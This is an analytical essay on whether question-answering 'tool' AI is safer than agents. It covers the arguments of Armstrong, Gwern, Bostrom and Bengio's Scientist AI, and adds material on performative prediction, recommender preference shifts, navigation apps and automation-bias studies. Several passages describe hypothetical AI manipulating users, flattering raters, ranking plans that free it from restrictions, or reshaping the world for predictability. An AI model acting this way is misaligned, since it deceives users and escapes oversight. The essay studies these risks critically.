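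Yudkowsky thought that requiring explanations users can understand, an obvious fix, would make things worse, because the program would then have to choose among explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that if it tells him he will certainly die soon, he will kill himself, which ends the disease at no cost, so it tells him that. The example is far-fetched, but it follows from the scoring rule in the last column of the flood table. It couldn't happen under the other rule, because the program would not count the patient's reaction to the message.

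### Scoring advice by what follows from it

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a superintelligent tool with no objectives except the ones its users give it. An agent told to prevent human suffering might kill everyone, whereas the tool would only list that option and people would pick another. But the top entry on the list would probably be a long series of steps, such as funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, so users would depend on the tool's summary of where those steps lead. They couldn't train it to summarise well by comparing summaries unless they already knew what the plans would do.

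Armstrong then considered a plan that begins by killing particular people, one after another. After the second death, others would suspect something and stop, so the plan would fail, and a tool that predicted this would rank it low. The tool would rank highly the plans that nobody stops, either because they are good or because people notice the harm too late. It would also rank highly plans that use the tool itself, since it is the most capable resource its users have. Some of these plans would bring people back to it constantly for more advice, and others would free it from its restrictions. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent.

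His argument depends on the program taking into account that people might stop partway through a plan. If it instead scores each plan as if people had carried it out to the end, the murderous plan keeps its high score and appears on the list, where anyone can recognize and reject it. Developers could avoid the problem by scoring plans this way. Even if the program does account for people stopping, their reactions filter out plans that look bad. That could make the advice better or merely more appealing, depending on how easily the system can mislead its users.

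But advice that ignores how people respond is often poor advice, even in Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic. If an app sends thousands of drivers down the same empty side street, the street fills up. To avoid this, the app has to predict the effects of its own recommendations. That doesn't make it manipulative, as long as it compares only routes and not ways of persuading drivers to take them. An app that could invent a reason to avoid the motorway would be much more worrying. The danger therefore depends on what a system can vary as well as on how it scores the results.

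In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described further problems with oracles. According to Gwern's summary, an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Its understanding of an instruction such as "stay inside the box" might also change as it learned more about the world. A bad owner could still misuse an oracle that had none of these problems.

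The first two problems arise only if the oracle is trying to be right over many questions. A system that considers only the current question gains nothing if later ones are easier. Karnofsky excluded lasting goals from his definition of a tool, and part of his complaint was that the institute kept discussing oracles that already had goals and then finding them dangerous. Bostrom's list shows what could go wrong if developers give an oracle a lasting goal, deliberately or by accident in training, but it doesn't show that every system that answers questions will have one.

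### Why a simple score escapes most of these arguments

A typical child-maltreatment score is a weighted sum of numbers from a family's file. Computing it doesn't involve generating several possible scores and comparing what the caseworker would do after seeing each one. Armstrong's seductive plans, the patient's false prognosis and Bostrom's more predictable world all depend on such a comparison, so none of these concerns applies. Yudkowsky's point about uncheckable plans hardly applies either, because the score contains no plan. The score can still be wrong or unfair, like the sepsis tool, but researchers can find such faults by comparing scores with outcomes.

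A system doesn't have to be very intelligent for its answers to be selected by their effects, because training can do the selecting. Gwern mentions that YouTube went from predicting the next video a user would watch to using reinforcement learning, a method in which developers reward a system for the results of its outputs and adjust it to produce more of the rewarded ones. The system still only recommends videos for the user to choose from. But if the reward is viewing time, training strengthens whatever recommendations kept people watching, regardless of why they worked, so the system doesn't have to reason about its users.

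Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training chatbots on human ratings similarly rewards answers for their effect on the raters. They cite sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as a current example of AI behaving in ways its developers don't intend. Karnofsky expected no deception from a tool because nothing in it gives it a reason to mislead. That reasoning doesn't hold for a chatbot trained on approval, even if it only answers.

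### Competition from agents

Gwern's main argument is that people will abandon tools even if tools are safer. He gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that the person becomes the slowest step. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose software takes 50 minutes to assemble a file about a family, and a caseworker then takes 10 minutes to decide. The software's share is 5/6, so making it ten times faster makes the whole process 1 / (1/6 + 1/12) = 4 times as fast. Improving the software can't make the process more than six times as fast, because the caseworker still takes 10 minutes.

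| Software | Caseworker | Total | Speed-up from removing the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 1.2 times |
| 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 3 times |
| 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 21 times |

At first the office has little reason to remove the caseworker. Once the software is a hundred times faster, removing her would let the same process handle 21 times as many files. Gwern's own example is share trading, where a person who accounts for half of the delay in each decision prevents the firm from ever trading more than twice as fast. (He also says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The correct figure is 1/0.9, or about 11%.)

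The calculation covers only speed and assumes one person handles the files one at a time. An office can hire more caseworkers, though it has to pay them. It may also decide that wrongly dividing a family is far worse than losing ten minutes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

He also argues that the person eventually stops adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess is an unusually favourable case for automation, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and losing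 a game carries no legal liability.

The technical reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can choose to only answer, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help. His longer argument is that being able to choose improves learning. A medical trial that researchers can stop as soon as the evidence is clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a trial of fixed size. An AI system can likewise learn more from the same effort if it chooses which data to study, which parts of an image to examine closely, and how long to work on a hard question.

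Most of these choices, however, happen inside the computer. A system can extend its own computation by an hour and still hand its answer to a person. Gwern shows that a good adviser may need some of the methods people use to build agents. He doesn't show that it needs executive autonomy, except where learning requires experiments in the world, and people could carry those out for it, though more slowly. His argument is stronger against Karnofsky's view of a tool as a transparent calculation that involves nothing like planning.

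By late 2026 the economic forecast looks largely right for work such as programming, where companies sell agents that work for long periods without supervision. *From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mentions an AI system that moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At more than 35,000 lines a day, a person approving each line would have been by far the slowest step. Genewein and colleagues also expect that any mental work that still needs people will become a bottleneck, which will increase the pressure to automate it.

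Advice-only systems still exist, and measuring how much people hand over to AI in ordinary use requires usage records. The forecast about intelligence is harder to judge because there is no equally large system built purely as a tool to compare with leading models. Developers usually train those models first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, and the same model can answer or act.

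### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The main current attempt to defend non-agentic AI is "Scientist AI", a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. Bengio shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the ability to act, and eliminate the goals.

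Their design has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories to explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An "inference machine" then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. For example, suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the evidence about a drug equally well, but one puts the chance of serious harm at 60% and the other at 2%. The system should answer 31%. A system that used only the second theory would answer 2%, which is much too confident.

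The system would also treat written claims differently from how a chatbot does. If its data contains the sentence "this drug is safe", it records that somebody wrote this and looks for an explanation. The drug might be safe, or the writer might have been mistaken or paid to say so. If asked whether the drug is safe, the system should give the probability that it is, not the reply a person would be likely to write.

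Bengio and colleagues concede a good deal to Karnofsky's critics. An oracle's answers inform its users' decisions, so they accept that one could view it as an agent that acts through other people. If it aimed at accuracy over the long run, making the world more predictable would be a good strategy. Even an honest predictor might find several answers that would each come true if it announced them, and so be free to pick one. Their design includes several measures against these problems:

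- Training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the model's internal settings. The system gets no reward for an answer that changed the world.
- Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the initial weights on theories. The system rejects questions with contradictory premises, because any answer would fit them.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody acted on the answer, so that the system ignores its own influence.
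- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.
- Theories with hidden goals need a longer description, and each extra bit halves a theory's initial weight. Ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

The fixed training data matters most, because it removes the process that taught YouTube's recommender to hold people's attention. The promise of a single correct answer is weaker in practice, because a neural network with limited computing power only approximates the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on small theories in particular domains, and that the threat from theories with hidden goals needs more research.

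The design also doesn't stop a user from turning the system into an agent. Someone could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed the results back, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers, but they say that technical measures alone can't deal with this and that laws and treaties are also needed.

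### Results and criticism from 2026

Bengio and colleagues (2026) turn part of this argument into a theorem. They consider all the predictors that training could produce with about the same level of error. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to understate the danger on many separate questions, in a coordinated way, and get past a safety check each time. Very few possible predictors would do this by chance. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training has favoured some over others, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

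Those numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them in a working system. They expect *C* to be small because their training method never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This also rules out choosing between two versions of a model by checking which made fewer errors after release. Few companies currently train their products that way, so the theorem gives no assurance about today's chatbots.

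The theorem also covers only one kind of failure, in which the predictor develops a harmful aim that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. A fault like the one in the sepsis tool could therefore occur in a system that met every condition of the theorem. They also describe what converting raw text into labelled statements must achieve, but do not provide a finished method for doing it.

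Another dispute concerns answers that affect what they predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if its answer had no effect, because the user no longer lives in that world once she has read the answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. An answer of 10% may keep investors away and so prove accurate, while an answer of 90% may bring in the money and effort that make it accurate. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is therefore making a decision about her company.

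The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues leaves such choices to separate software that follows written, auditable rules. Heitzig would have the oracle report a whole set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has nothing left to choose. Either approach could limit the influence of a hidden preference in the oracle. The answer would still affect the company, and Heitzig doesn't think anyone should want to prevent that, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. His solution could also make the oracle less useful, because a founder learns little from an answer like "between 10% and 90%".

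An undated post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, criticises the project more broadly. One complaint is that if someone asked the system how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an agent to do it. That is possible, but people would still have to build the agent, and the second copy of the system is meant to catch dangerous answers. The other complaint is that science requires action. Data may show that people who take a drug recover more often without showing whether the drug is the reason, and researchers often need an experiment to find out. Bengio's plan allows the system to propose experiments for people to perform. This answers the objection in principle, but people would then be carrying out the slowest step, where Gwern expects them to lose to agents.

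Bengio has moved partly towards Gwern's position. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". He now plans to turn the honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can show that this is safe, but the published theorem does not cover it. He also said he had come to think that catastrophe was probably more likely to come from people using AI to seize power than from a loss of control over AI. An honest predictor would do nothing to prevent people from seizing power and might help them do it.

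Scientist AI also has far less funding than its competitors. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of the system at scale, which evidently had not yet been done. The most careful defence of the tool view is about a system that nobody has fully built yet.

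### Answers that a computer can check

The tool view is strongest when a user doesn't have to trust the system at all, as with some mathematical proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-produced proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean too.

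Mathematicians would need a long time to check hundreds of manuscripts by hand, but a program can check proofs written in Lean. It applies the same fixed rules to every line, so a flattering explanation or a hidden motive cannot make it accept a false step. People still need to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they asked about, but both are usually small tasks compared with following a long proof. Checking proofs this way answers Yudkowsky's objection that users can't follow a powerful system's reasoning, and it works the same whether an oracle, an agent or a person wrote the proof.

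Checking that an answer is correct does not show that it is harmless. Genewein and colleagues also cite an AI system that found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These flaws could give a user more control of a computer than intended. Engineers can run a test program to confirm such a flaw and then fix it, but an attacker can run the same program and use the flaw to break in.

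Few questions allow this kind of check. The question must be stated exactly, and there must be a procedure that settles whether an answer is right. Formal mathematics qualifies, as do puzzles such as factoring a large number. Software qualifies if someone has specified exactly what it must do, but most programmers rely on tests, which cover only some of the situations in which a program will run. Checking a proposed drug takes years of trials.

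A forecast is even harder to check, because one outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was right. If a system gives a family a 20% risk, that figure could be right whether or not the predicted event happens. Researchers need several hundred similar cases to tell a true rate of 20% from one of 25%. Even that may not be enough in child protection, because a caseworker's visit prompted by the score can change what happens to the child, and nobody finds out what would have happened without it.

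## Mathematical models of predictions that change outcomes

The maltreatment score is one of many predictions that can change the outcomes they predict. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the study of these predictions to work on economic forecasting in 1928. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a general framework for studying such predictions in machine learning. A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

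The software in this framework only outputs predictions, but people react to them, and their reactions change the data. The mathematics can therefore show what a system that cannot act on its own could cause if people respond to it.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Write *L*(*A*, *B*) for the average error of model *A* on the data that people generate while model *B* is in use. More formally, it is the expected value of ℓ(*z*; *A*), where ℓ is a measure of error and the data point *z* comes from *D*(*B*), the distribution of data under model *B*. Perdomo and colleagues' two main definitions then look like this:

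- Model *A* is performatively stable if *L*(*A*, *A*) ≤ *L*(*B*, *A*) for every alternative *B*.
- Model *A* is performatively optimal if *L*(*A*, *A*) ≤ *L*(*B*, *B*) for every alternative *B*.

Developers who retrain a stable model on data from its own use get the same model back. To find an optimal model, they would have to judge each candidate on the data its use would produce. A model can therefore be optimal partly because it makes people easier to predict.

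### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast *p* of the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If *p* is below 0.5, most readers stay calm and the true probability *q* is 0.10. If *p* is 0.5 or more, they panic and *q* is 0.95. The expected squared error of the forecast is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second remains even when the forecast equals that probability, because a run either happens or doesn't.

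| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of 10% and 95% are both accurate once the newspaper publishes them, and both are performatively stable. Only 95% is performatively optimal, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one that happens one time in ten. Choosing the forecast with the smallest error therefore favours the more predictable outcome, whether or not it is the worse one. If the chance of a run had been only 2% when readers were calm, the reassuring forecast would have had an error of 0.0196 and been optimal instead.

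Suppose a news agency tests two finished models on 1,000 banks each. The first always puts the chance of a run at 10%, and 100 of its banks suffer runs. The second always puts it at 95%, and 950 of its banks do. The second model has about half the error of the first, so the agency keeps it, even though its forecasts caused about 850 additional runs.

Retraining can produce the same result without anyone comparing models. If the newspaper starts by publishing 60%, runs follow in 95% of cases, and a model retrained on those cases predicts 95% from then on. If it starts by publishing 30%, the retrained model predicts 10% from then on. Neither process needs software that acts or has goals, since each model could be a single number stored in a file.

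An accuracy audit would not catch the problem, because the alarming model predicts a run with 95% probability and runs follow 95% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but also finds that such predictions are often undesirable. A real newspaper would notice 950 failing banks, but it would be much less likely to notice that its forecasts had raised the rate of runs from 10% to 12%.

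The final forecast depends on the starting point here because of how the readers react. Hardt studies a milder case, in which the outcome is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the prediction. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% plus half of the published forecast. If a newspaper first forecasts 100%, runs occur in 80% of cases. It retrains and forecasts 80%, and runs occur in 70% of cases. The next round gives 65%, and the forecasts approach 60%. They also approach 60% if the newspaper starts at zero.

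When predictions influence outcomes more strongly, simply retraining the model makes its predictions keep growing. For example, a video might hold viewers for 10 minutes on its own, with each predicted minute adding 1.5 minutes because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Successive predictions would be 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes, and so on. Hardt shows that developers can stop this by penalising large predictions during training. With a penalty of three times the squared prediction, the model settles at a prediction of 4 minutes, while people watch for 16. It still ranks videos correctly by quality if promotion affects them all equally, but it no longer predicts viewing time accurately.

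### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, scores forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The 2025 paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that most work on these rules assumes forecasts don't affect the events they predict, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

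*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is published. In the example where the chance of a run is 30% plus half the forecast, the only honest forecast is 60%, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecaster who exaggerates by publishing 100% raises the chance of a run from 60% to 80% and gets a better score, with an expected error of 0.20.

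Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast normally scores best) has cases like this. They also show that if the influence of forecasts varies smoothly and somewhat randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount.

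These results apply to forecasters who account for their own influence, or to training that rewards them as if they did. The results don't show that a typical forecasting program accounts for its influence. The simulations also used simple, invented relationships between forecasts and outcomes, so the figure of 0.10 is not an estimate of the error in a real bank forecast.

For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the user likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules make the rewards very uneven, and Oesterheld and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. Even under these rules, if several forecasts would be accurate, either the highest or the lowest of them earns the highest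 reward. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can change users' tastes as well as a single outcome. Engagement measures, such as clicks or viewing time, don't distinguish between satisfying users' existing tastes and giving them new ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates this problem.

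In their simulation, a user's tastes are a point on a circle, like a compass bearing. The recommender shows the user several items, and she picks one, usually one that suits her tastes. Her tastes then drift towards ones she expects the recommender to satisfy more easily. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory. They also made users at certain bearings choose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from those users.

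The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step, another to maximise it over the long run, and a third to maximise long-run engagement with a penalty for changing users' tastes. They then judged what users chose by three standards: the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

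| Training aim | Engagement with current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. It moved users strongly towards one region of the circle. The recommender that optimized only for the next step moved them in the same direction, but less far, so the shift did not depend entirely on planning ahead.

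The penalty worked in the simulation, but the high values in the last two columns are expected, because those columns measure what the penalised recommender was trained to increase. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-run recommender, according to Carroll and colleagues' own figures. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising would be unlikely to agree.

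The results depend on how the researchers designed the simulated users. They deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. They acknowledge that real settings may not have this property. Real people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their feeds. The paper says that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

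### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is to ask only about things that the answer can't affect. A newspaper could ask whether a bank's accounts contain an error instead of whether depositors will panic. People might still panic when they read the answer, but that wouldn't make the answer true. This remedy is limited because most advisory systems exist to answer questions that people will act on; a caseworker, for example, would have no use for a maltreatment score that could not affect any family.

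Oesterheld and colleagues mention a less strict version, which is to use an honest forecaster only where exactly one answer is accurate and that answer is desirable. But to check this, the user would need to know how people would react to every possible forecast.

Another remedy is to score only answers that nobody reads. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author discussed oracles scored this way in 2017. Suppose the newspaper picks 50 of every 1,000 forecasts at random, withholds them from readers, and scores the software on those alone. Without a forecast to alarm depositors, 10% of these banks suffer runs. A scored forecast of 95% cannot cause the run that would make it accurate, so the software scores best by answering 10%.

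The newspaper now learns from only one case in twenty. It also has to withhold 50 forecasts, which would be hard to defend if they were warnings about children. And the answers describe a world in which nobody received them, which was Heitzig's objection to a similar approach. Such answers are useful to a mayor who wants to know how many people a flood would kill without a warning, but a driver gains nothing from learning that a road would have been clear if nobody had received the app's forecast.

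Researchers don't always have to withhold predictions to estimate what would happen if an organisation weren't using prediction software. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a way to predict this by combining records from periods with and without the software. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting predictor stays the same when developers retrain it. But it doesn't minimise error when people use it, so someone who judges it by ordinary accuracy may prefer a worse system.

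Developers can also train a model in a way that ignores the effect of its answers on outcomes. In each round, they treat the outcomes as fixed, adjust the forecast to fit them, and publish the new forecast. This way, training doesn't reward the model for making the outcomes easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this method leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and the Scientist AI proposal relies on the same general idea.

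With this kind of training, nobody chooses which honest forecast the model ends up with. The newspaper that retrained its model from 60% to 95% was already training it this way. The protection also disappears if a company trains several models this way and then keeps whichever proves most accurate in use, as the news agency did.

Audits are another option. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds them to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Someone would have to carry out and pay for the audits.

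None of these remedies needs a scientific breakthrough, which favours the view that the risk is ordinary, at least for simple forecasting systems. But each requires the operator to give up something useful, such as data, engagement or answers to the questions that matter most. A company whose customers can't see the harm has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

### Traffic and navigation apps

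The models prove that a system can influence outcomes without being an agent, provided that people respond to its output and their response affects what it predicts or recommends. For the influence to consistently favor a particular direction, someone must also select or retrain the system based on the results. The models can't show how often these conditions hold or how strong the effect is. Its strength can also change over time. For example, the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes an extension in which people trust a system less after it makes inaccurate predictions.

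Navigation apps are useful for studying real effects because they advise huge numbers of drivers, who remain free to take another road. Unlike the bank forecast, their traffic predictions tend to be self-defeating, because drivers fill the roads that an app shows as clear.

Most studies of the overall effect are simulations, and they disagree. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated Salt Lake City for Google, using traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic. It found that the app's users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions.

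*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers following a navigation app. When everyone followed one, drivers used up to 14% fewer road segments than when nobody did. The effect on emissions in heavy traffic varied widely. In Rome, emissions rose by 9.1% when everyone used Bing Maps and by 2.2% when everyone used Google Maps. In Milan, they fell by 19 to 22% when everyone used Google Maps or TomTom.

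These simulations used routes that the apps recommend for typical traffic, not live conditions, so the simulated apps couldn't redirect drivers away from a jam their advice had caused, as a real app might. The study is therefore better evidence that identical advice concentrates traffic than of how much congestion apps cause today.

Google has also run an experiment on real roads (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). The company chose about 100 often-congested road segments in each of ten large American cities. For six months, it alternated by day between its normal algorithm and one that steered drivers away from those segments onto alternatives that took about the same time. Comparing whole days across a city captures effects on every driver, including those who don't use the app.

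The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times.

Google ran the experiment on its own product and compared two kinds of advice, rather than cities with and without navigation apps. So the experiment doesn't show whether these apps reduce congestion overall. It does show that a company can measurably change traffic across a city through recommendations alone, and in this case traffic improved. Google also decided which roads to relieve. In Atlanta, the new advice moved traffic off the central highway and onto roads mostly around the edge of the region.

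## Experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

A prediction can change an outcome only if people respond to it. Experimenters can measure how strongly individuals respond by deliberately showing them wrong advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily and to discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker opens an investigation because of a high risk score even though nothing in the file is concerning. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker overlooks a note about a child's broken arm because the score is low.

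In the usual experiment, researchers mix correct and incorrect advice and count how often people follow it. Often the researchers write the advice themselves, which lets them choose exactly which advice is wrong, and tell participants that it came from a machine.

The resulting percentages are easy to misread because published studies calculate the rate of automation bias in different ways. Suppose people make 1,000 judgements with AI advice, and the advice is wrong in 400 cases. In 300 of those cases they would have been right alone, but in 60 of the 300 they give up the right answer for the wrong advice. The rate of automation bias is then 6% of all judgements, 15% of judgements with wrong advice, or 20% of judgements with wrong advice that people would have got right alone.

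### Mammograms and tissue slides

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A suggested rating appeared with each image, and the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the clinical evidence published in October, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

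| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases with misleading suggestions right. The table compares readers' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, but doesn't include their accuracy with no suggestion. Some of the gap comes from right suggestions helping readers, so the table can't show how far wrong ones lowered their accuracy below its unaided level.

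In an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They evidently took the lack of a prompt as some reassurance. Sánchez treats the result as only tentative evidence, because the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes.

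In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again with an AI system's predictions on screen. The predictions, including the errors, came from a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum share of tumour cells a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing.

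In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The expert corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct one in 38. The reported automation bias rate of about 7% is these 38 cases as a share of all 560 assisted estimates. It would be higher as a share of correct first judgements, or of cases where the AI was wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Estimates like these vary a good deal between experts, and probably from one week to the next, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

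The AI still brought the average estimate closer to the truth. Without a time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. With ten seconds per image, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. So advice can improve estimates on average and still make some decisions wrong, if those decisions depend on a threshold. The effect of time pressure matters for a caseworker who has two minutes per report. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

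Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. The researchers call this anchoring, but it isn't obviously a mistake. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and they cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards well-meant advice is rational. Worryingly, the experts also moved, though less far, towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates.

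Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends partly on the system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. In 9.1% of them, the pathologist had been wrong unaided but was right with the AI. Changes from right to wrong were less common.

### Trained physicians and West Point cadets

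Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who had studied AI would still follow bad advice from it. The 44 participants, who worked in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

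*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points on each of them. Physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

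A study of future army officers looks much more reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw a recommendation, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

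In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

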